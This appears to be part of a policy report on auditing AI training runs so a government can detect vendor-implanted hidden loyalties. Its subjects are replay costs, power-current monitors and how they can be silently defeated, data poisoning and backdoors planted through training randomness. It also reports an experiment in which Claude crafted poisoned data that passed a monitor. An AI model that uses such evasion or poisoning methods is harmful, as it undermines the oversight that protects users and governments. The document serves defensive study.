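A checkpoint from which an auditor can replay training needs about 14 bytes per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes, a higher-precision copy of it takes 4, and the optimizer's two running averages take 8. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 14 TB per checkpoint, or 14 petabytes for a thousand checkpoints. OPEN-1B keeps no higher-precision copy, so it needs 10 bytes per parameter. All of its roughly 810 checkpoints would take about 13 TB, less than one checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model.

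At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, a thousand checkpoints would cost $280,000 a month to store, which a frontier vendor could easily afford. But Banerjee and Aarne note that a comprehensive audit trail would need a snapshot at every step, which they expect to create major storage bottlenecks. For a run of 100,000 steps, the snapshots would fill 1.4 million terabytes and cost $28 million a month to store.

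Saving fewer checkpoints makes each segment longer and more expensive to replay. For example, a run on 10,000 GPUs for 100 days would use 24 million GPU-hours and cost $60 million at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. With a thousand checkpoints, each segment would take 24,000 GPU-hours, so an auditor with 500 similar GPUs would need two days to replay one.

Replaying 1% of the run would therefore cost $600,000 and take 20 days. Replaying 45% would cost $27 million and take about two and a half years on the same 500 GPUs, or 45 days on 10,000. If the vendor had falsified five segments, the smaller audit would have about a 5% chance of catching at least one, and the larger about 95%. A government might spend $27 million to check a model it planned to use across its intelligence agencies, but it couldn't do this for every model or every update.

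Making the run exactly repeatable could cost much more than either bill. If OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown carried over, training would cost $300 million instead of $60 million. The slowdown also affected OPEN-1B's quality. Because of it and limited resources, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as many tokens as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo. Giving the auditor identical GPUs might avoid much of the extra cost.

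### Training that nobody declared

A valid record of one training run does not cover the vendor's other models, which can bias the declared model even if the delivered weights match the declared run. For example, the vendor could secretly train a second model to favour a principal, then use it to grade the declared model's answers during training. Every step of the declared run would replay correctly, and the bias would appear in the record only as scores. A declaration should therefore identify every model that wrote or scored training data, and each of those models needs its own training record.

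*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. To rule out undeclared work, a verifier has to account for everything that known data centres did and also look for hidden ones. One way to account for the known data centres is to add up the declared work and compare it with what their chips could have done. The cluster in the example above had a million GPU-days available, so if the declared work explained only 900,000, the vendor would have to account for the other 100,000.

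That kind of accounting could reveal a second frontier run, but a small fine-tuning job that implants a loyalty might take 100 GPU-days, or 0.01% of the total. No realistic estimate of a data centre's output would be precise enough to detect it.

Inspecting chips has the same limitation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that chips should occasionally save a hash of the weights they hold in memory, for inspectors to collect later. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would need to check about 24,000. Fine-tuning is outside the proposal's scope.

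### Listening to the power supply

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a way to detect smaller jobs. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A statistical model learned the current's pattern during that work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

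With complete recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways, such as running it alongside normal answers or changing its timing. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on honest and complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings entirely, the failure was obvious, because the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time. A worse failure occurred when the idle recordings were left out of the data used to train the model on normal activity but included in the data used to set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms.

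An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs. The monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Verifiers would need to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with disguised training. They should also record on several days, because a model based on one day's recordings wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

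The test used one GPU running a 168-million-parameter model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. The declared work didn't include training. The sensor might therefore help an agency check that a vendor's inference servers aren't secretly training a model. It would help much less during a declared training run, because a batch with poisoned documents should draw about the same current as a clean one.

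Baker and colleagues suggest supplementing such devices with interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. The value of these measures depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A secret frontier run would involve a large staff, but implanting a loyalty in a model might involve only two or three people.

### Who gets to see the data?

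A full audit must protect the vendor's trade secrets. One option is to run it in a secure room, like the isolated cluster that Choi and colleagues suggest for replay, and release only whether the checks passed. For a frontier model this room would be a small data centre, since just holding one 14 TB checkpoint would take at least 175 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The cluster also couldn't contact live websites, so it would have to replay reinforcement learning from saved responses.

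Another option is to give an independent auditor direct access, as Xia and colleagues do. *Verde* (2025) instead has several trainers do the same job and a referee settle disagreements. Only one trainer has to be honest, but the trainers mustn't collude or depend on the same data centre. Using Verde would at least double the cost of the $60 million run and require the vendor to share its secrets with another company capable of training frontier models.

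*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights on the vendor's premises. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. An 80-layer model trained for 3,000 steps would have 20,000 blocks if each covered four layers for three steps. During training, the vendor saves the values that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later chooses some blocks, and a TEE recomputes them and returns only the result. The TEE never has to hold the whole model, and ordinary GPUs do the original training at close to full speed.

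AFTUNE assumes that the customer supplied the training data, whereas the agency's vendor supplies its own. It also excludes attacks on the TEE, although the vendor would control the building that houses it. Zero-knowledge proofs over committed data would avoid relying on the hardware, but they would require far more computation, and it may still be that no one has read the data.

Somebody has to read the data to look for a secret loyalty, so the agency's best choice is probably an independent auditor in a secure room. AFTUNE could then help show that the run used the data the auditor had read.

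### How mature is each method?

| Method | Largest demonstration | Added cost | Whom the agency must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Every model added to NVIDIA's catalogue since March 2025 | Seconds to minutes per check | Whoever controls the signing key | Product |
| Transparency logs | Sigstore's public log | A small proof per signature, plus monitoring | Independent witnesses and whoever watches the log | Product, with few witnesses |
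| Attested training | A 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch on one GPU | Perhaps 20% more training time | Chip makers and whoever guards the machines | Prototype on commercial hardware |
| Replay | 1.61 billion parameters for pretraining, 14 billion for fine-tuning | The share replayed, plus up to five times the training cost for exact results on any hardware | An auditor who sees the data and weights | Prototype |
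| Zero-knowledge proofs | Single fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Thousands of times the cost of each step | The proof system and its software | Research prototype |

The two finished products give the weakest evidence about training because they show only who vouched for a record and when. The methods that test the record itself are all still prototypes.

### What the feasibility assessments conclude

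*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. It classed physical inspection as "currently deployable" and attested training and proof-of-learning as still requiring research and development. Ansari concluded that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of the technology in 2025. They found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but expected that determined states could evade checks based on chips and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about the near term in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), because greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology.

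The assessments differ most over what to rely on in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart emphasise inspection, while Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblowing the easiest measures to start. Ansari rates inspection as ready but warns that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. For the agency, inspectors could make it much harder to tamper with attested hardware, but inspecting servers wouldn't reveal a poisoned document.

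Researchers also disagree about how far attested hardware has come. Ansari, relying on earlier work, wrote in April 2026 that protected GPU computing didn't yet support several GPUs at once. Jin and colleagues considered it impractical to train a large model entirely inside TEEs. Asad and Grunseid's training tests on eight protected GPUs suggest that both judgements are too pessimistic for a single server, but they don't show whether protected training is practical on a cluster of a thousand servers.

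Remedies that need new chips will take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that building usage meters into AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have them. Memory encryption that resists physical attacks could take about as long. A prototype for sampled proofs might arrive sooner if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues meet their three-year estimate.

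Cost will also affect what vendors accept. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that vendors would comply much more readily with checks that added 1% to the cost of training than with ones that added 20%. It suggests that they start now by publishing hashes of their training records. Hashing and storage are cheap enough for this, but a vendor has to begin before the training run starts. If it discards its checkpoints and never commits to its data, a later buyer will have nothing reliable to replay.

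## Does a verified training run mean the model has no hidden loyalty?

No, verification can show that the vendor trained the model exactly as it declared, but the declared run may itself have taught the model the loyalty. In the toy replay, the auditor caught the vendor because the fourth training example was undeclared. If the vendor had declared it with the other three, the run would have passed every check. Treating a verified run as a safe one repeats the mistake of trusting the SolarWinds update because its signature was valid.

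A vendor's willingness to open its training records doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty. The vendor may not know that the data is poisoned, or may have disguised the poison so well that it can safely show the data to anyone. In some simple models, a vendor could even plant a backdoor through the random numbers used in training and leave the data clean.

### Poison in the declared data

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

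The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest models, which had 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. The models otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the situations meant to activate it after training on about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act. A simple backdoor, in which a set phrase produced a set reply, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.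 A loyalty therefore probably needs far more than 250 documents, which gives an auditor more to find.

Clean training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. This supports replaying the end of a run in full.

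A vendor can declare poisoned data in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules. DeepSeek could have declared that run truthfully and passed every check on claims 1 to 3.

Filtering the data makes such attacks harder, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop them. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a model with 5 trillion parameters, those 250,000 would make up only 0.00029% of the training tokens. They also note that a real filter would discard some harmless data, so a stricter one could make the model less capable.

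### Data that looks harmless

An auditor who reads every training document may still miss poisoned data. In subliminal learning, a model with a particular trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on the text. For example, random-looking strings of numbers written by a model that prefers owls can make a second model prefer owls too. The effect nearly disappeared when researchers tried it between models from different families.

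Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version that works across model families. They told one model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer in which a filter found any trace of the target. One surviving answer from the pro-UK data defines an API as "A software intermediary." Other companies' models still learned to favour the target when trained on the remaining answers.

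The team tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, a language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked looked for poisoned answers, but it flagged at most 5.8% of them. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked questions such as what its favourite leader, country or religion was. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

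| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Answers removed by the informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filters did catch every example of an older attack that used an odd trigger word. But even a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which a real auditor wouldn't have, stopped only one of four attacks on a smaller model.

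This attack needs much more control over the data than the one Souly and colleagues tested. Its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of them. An outsider who slips a few pages onto the web couldn't reach such a high percentage, but an executive who controls a fine-tuning stage could. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and they planted a preference, which is very different from a goal that the model pursues. Draganov and colleagues also didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

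The poison was hard to see in the answers but obvious in the instructions given to the model that wrote them. A vendor should therefore declare which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and what instructions it received. Banerjee and Aarne already recommend recording the model. If the vendor generated the data in an attested job, the auditor could check the instructions too. Draganov and colleagues suggest combining records of where data came from with audits of whole datasets and the finished model.

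In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether Claude could, by itself, write harmless-looking training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in broadly harmful ways. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by putting the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

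The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the experiment produced general misalignment rather than loyalty to someone. But a vendor's leaders would have the same advantage as Claude, because they could test their poisoned data against the company's own filters. The agency's auditor should therefore screen the data with tools that the vendor hasn't seen.

### Backdoors planted through randomness

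*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants guaranteed approval, which they get by slightly changing the amount they ask for. Testing the program on ordinary applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because almost none of them would contain the right change.

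The researchers proved that, for two simple kinds of model, the company could plant the backdoor while following the bank's training procedure on the bank's data. It would only have to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank had the finished model, the data and those random numbers, it couldn't feasibly tell the model from one without a backdoor. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

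The models were networks with one hidden layer and classifiers based on random Fourier features, both far simpler than a language model. Nobody has shown that the same method could give the agency's model a hidden loyalty. But the proof is a good reason to verify the source of a run's random numbers, as well as its data and code.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' rule for calculating the seed from the data would also help, because a vendor can't choose a hash's output. The vendor could still try many values of $r$, which the rule lets it pick freely, but the auditor could prevent this by choosing $r$ after the vendor has committed to the data.

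The order of the data needs the same protection. Reversing the examples in the toy replay changed the final weight, so a vendor that controls the order can steer the weight without changing any data. Teaching a language model a loyalty this way would be far harder than moving one weight, but fixing the seed in advance removes the risk with almost no extra work.

### Fewer places to hide an implant

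Binding makes it harder to plant a backdoor outside the declared run. Goldwasser and colleagues describe another method that adds a backdoor to any finished classifier. Someone who can only query the model couldn't feasibly find an input on which the altered and original versions differ. But the altered model is no longer the output of the declared run, so an auditor could catch the change by comparing the model's hash with the one in an honest attestation or training record.

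A vendor that can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers has to put the implant in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well a backdoor can be hidden this way. Suppose an auditor has the model's weights and a set of inputs, each labelled to show whether it activates the backdoor. If poisoned examples could teach the vendor's model to recognise the trigger, the auditor can train a model in the same way on the labelled inputs to recognise it too, using no more examples than the vendor did.

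In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that was useful to the attacker, which is consistent with the proof.

The proof doesn't cover chosen random numbers or direct changes to the weights, so it is more useful when other checks have ruled these out. It probably doesn't cover the attack in *Phantom Transfer* either, because the poisoned examples there look very different from the questions that reveal the preference. An auditor also needs labelled inputs, which Kaneko expects to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. The result would therefore help an agency understand a known backdoor more than find an unknown one.

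### Screening the data that the vendor really used

Lamerton and Roger compared questioning a model with screening its training data. They used five ways of questioning their models and collected 30 answers for each. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty detected nothing, and describing the situation that activated the loyalty didn't help. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time, and most succeeded less often or not at all.

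They then mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of trouble. The table covers the conversations given the highest rating.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Given the highest rating | Really poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
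| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell with dilution, but these counts are too small to show exactly how fast. Each sample had two false alarms, so precision fell mainly because the samples contained fewer poisoned conversations to find. After dilution, the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the situations meant to activate it. The researchers had added clean conversations while keeping the number of times the model saw poisoned ones roughly constant.

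With a 2% false alarm rate, reviewers of a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 conversations would have about 1,000 harmless ones to read, which is manageable. The pretraining data for the 13-billion-parameter models in Souly and colleagues' study would contain about 260 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens, and the same rate would produce more than 5 million false alarms. Checking a small random sample wouldn't work either, because 100 documents would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. An auditor with limited time should start with the later stages of training, where the datasets are smaller and probably less strictly vetted.

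Screening is of little use to the agency unless the auditor has the data that the vendor really used. Binding means the vendor can't just delete the poisoned conversations from the copy it hands over, because it has to show them to the auditor or falsify the record. When a loyalty takes tens of thousands of examples, they are also harder to leave out of the record than 250 documents would be. If they are spread evenly through the run, nearly every segment will contain some, and replaying a few segments should expose the omission.

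Screening the training data can also make it easier to question the model. To test 100 possible principals in 100 situations, with 20 conversations each, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. If the flagged data keeps mentioning one politician, the auditor can start with that politician. The auditor should also ask the same questions about other politicians, and put them to an untouched model. Lamerton and Roger found that even models with no planted loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when the questions were extreme enough.

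The weights can provide a separate check on the data. Microsoft has built a scanner that searches a model's weights for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger, and the scanner uses these fragments to find the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might miss a loyalty that takes different forms in different situations.

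An auditor with verified training data could search it for fragments that the scanner recovers. A long, distinctive passage that is missing from the declared data would suggest that the vendor trained on undeclared data. This would only be a lead, because language models also generate text that was not in their training data.

Checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders should examine a run's intermediate checkpoints, training data and reward signals because tests of the finished model aren't enough. Apollo is concerned with models that develop and hide goals of their own, but the same method could help with a planted loyalty. If a model starts favouring a company between two checkpoints, an auditor can concentrate on the data used between them. This works only if the checkpoints are genuine, so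 it also depends on the binding evidence.

### Finding the cause years later

A vendor that plants a loyalty through declared data leaves evidence in a record that it can't change without detection. Suppose an analyst notices in 2029 that a model bought in 2026 plays down evidence against one contractor. Investigators could search the original data for that contractor's name. Banerjee and Aarne consider this targeted search more tractable than general filtering for any possible poison. They also recommend logging every change to the data, so investigators can find where the poison entered.

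Investigators could then return to a checkpoint from before the suspicious documents and repeat the next part of the run without them. If the behaviour no longer appeared, they would have strong evidence that the documents caused it. They would still need other evidence to show who added the documents and whether that person meant to create a loyalty. Without a verified record, the vendor could blame an unknown intruder or produce a cleaned-up dataset.

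The prospect of such an investigation should deter some people, particularly employees who would have to put their names to a change in the data. It would deter a foreign state less, since the people responsible might be out of reach. The agency also needs someone other than the vendor to keep a copy of the data, because a hash can prove that a file is the original but can't be used to recover it.

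### False assurance

Verification could make the agency less safe if officials treat it as a substitute for other checks. They might give the model more sensitive work or stop monitoring its outputs. A procurement form with a box marked "training verified" would encourage this. The certificate should state which data the auditor screened, how they screened it, and what they didn't examine. It shouldn't describe the model as "trusted" or "loyal".

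Outside reviews of AI companies can be narrower than they sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section containing that claim for the independent evaluator METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing.

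The reviewers were open about these terms and expected later reviews to have different ones. But a government told only that "an independent evaluator reviewed the risk" might assume that someone had examined the training data. An agency should insist that its auditor have direct access to the training record and that the vendor have no right to block an unfavourable finding.

### When the verifying government is the hidden principal

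Verification could also help a corrupt senior official who asks the vendor for a model that shields the official from investigation. The vendor could add the necessary data to the declared run, and the official's own staff would verify the run. The signatures would be valid, the attestation would be genuine and the replay would match, so the official could present the model to everyone else as verified.

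The official may not have to ask. FAI argues that companies whose business depends on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Four AI companies signed Pentagon agreements in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. FAI also describes evaluation as "dual-use", because the access that lets officials check a model for loyalties also lets them influence how it behaves.

FAI cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that officials are willing to pressure technology companies, but asking for posts to be removed is a much smaller request than asking for a model with a hidden loyalty.

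FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either within the Government Accountability Office or as a new body. It would have a legal right to test the models that government uses, and would report its results to Congress and publish them where possible. FAI expects some vendors to welcome this. A vendor under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it, which might discourage officials from asking. That reply would be much more convincing if the evaluator could see verified training data, because auditors in Lamerton and Roger's tests did poorly when they could only question the model.

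One reply is that the executive branch already has good reasons to look for hidden loyalties. FAI accepts this for loyalties to a foreign state or an AI company, and agrees that any administration should review the models it uses. The proposed evaluator would add to the executive's own checks, and would matter most for detecting loyalty to someone inside the executive.

A second worry is that the evaluator's work could become politicised. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this happens easily to government assessments of bias, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. An evaluator that answers to Congress would also be at risk, especially when the president's party controls both chambers. Checking a training record involves less judgement, since a hash either matches or doesn't. Deciding whether a document about a politician is poison or ordinary news would still be contentious, so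 the evaluator should publish its criteria before it sees the data.

Giving another organisation access to a frontier model also creates another place someone could steal it from. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns shouldn't stop safety-critical evaluation, and proposes standard levels of access. For the agency's model, the evaluator could work in the secure room described earlier and take away only its findings. The evaluator should be able to read the weights and data but not change them, so that it can't plant a loyalty of its own.

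Setting up the evaluator would also take time. FAI suggests that independent researchers start now with commercial models, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. That work wouldn't cover a model built specially for an intelligence agency, where a loyalty to an official could do more harm. For such a model, the vendor would need to send a copy of the training record directly to Congress's evaluator from the start, because the official under suspicion could have had access to a copy that came through the agency.
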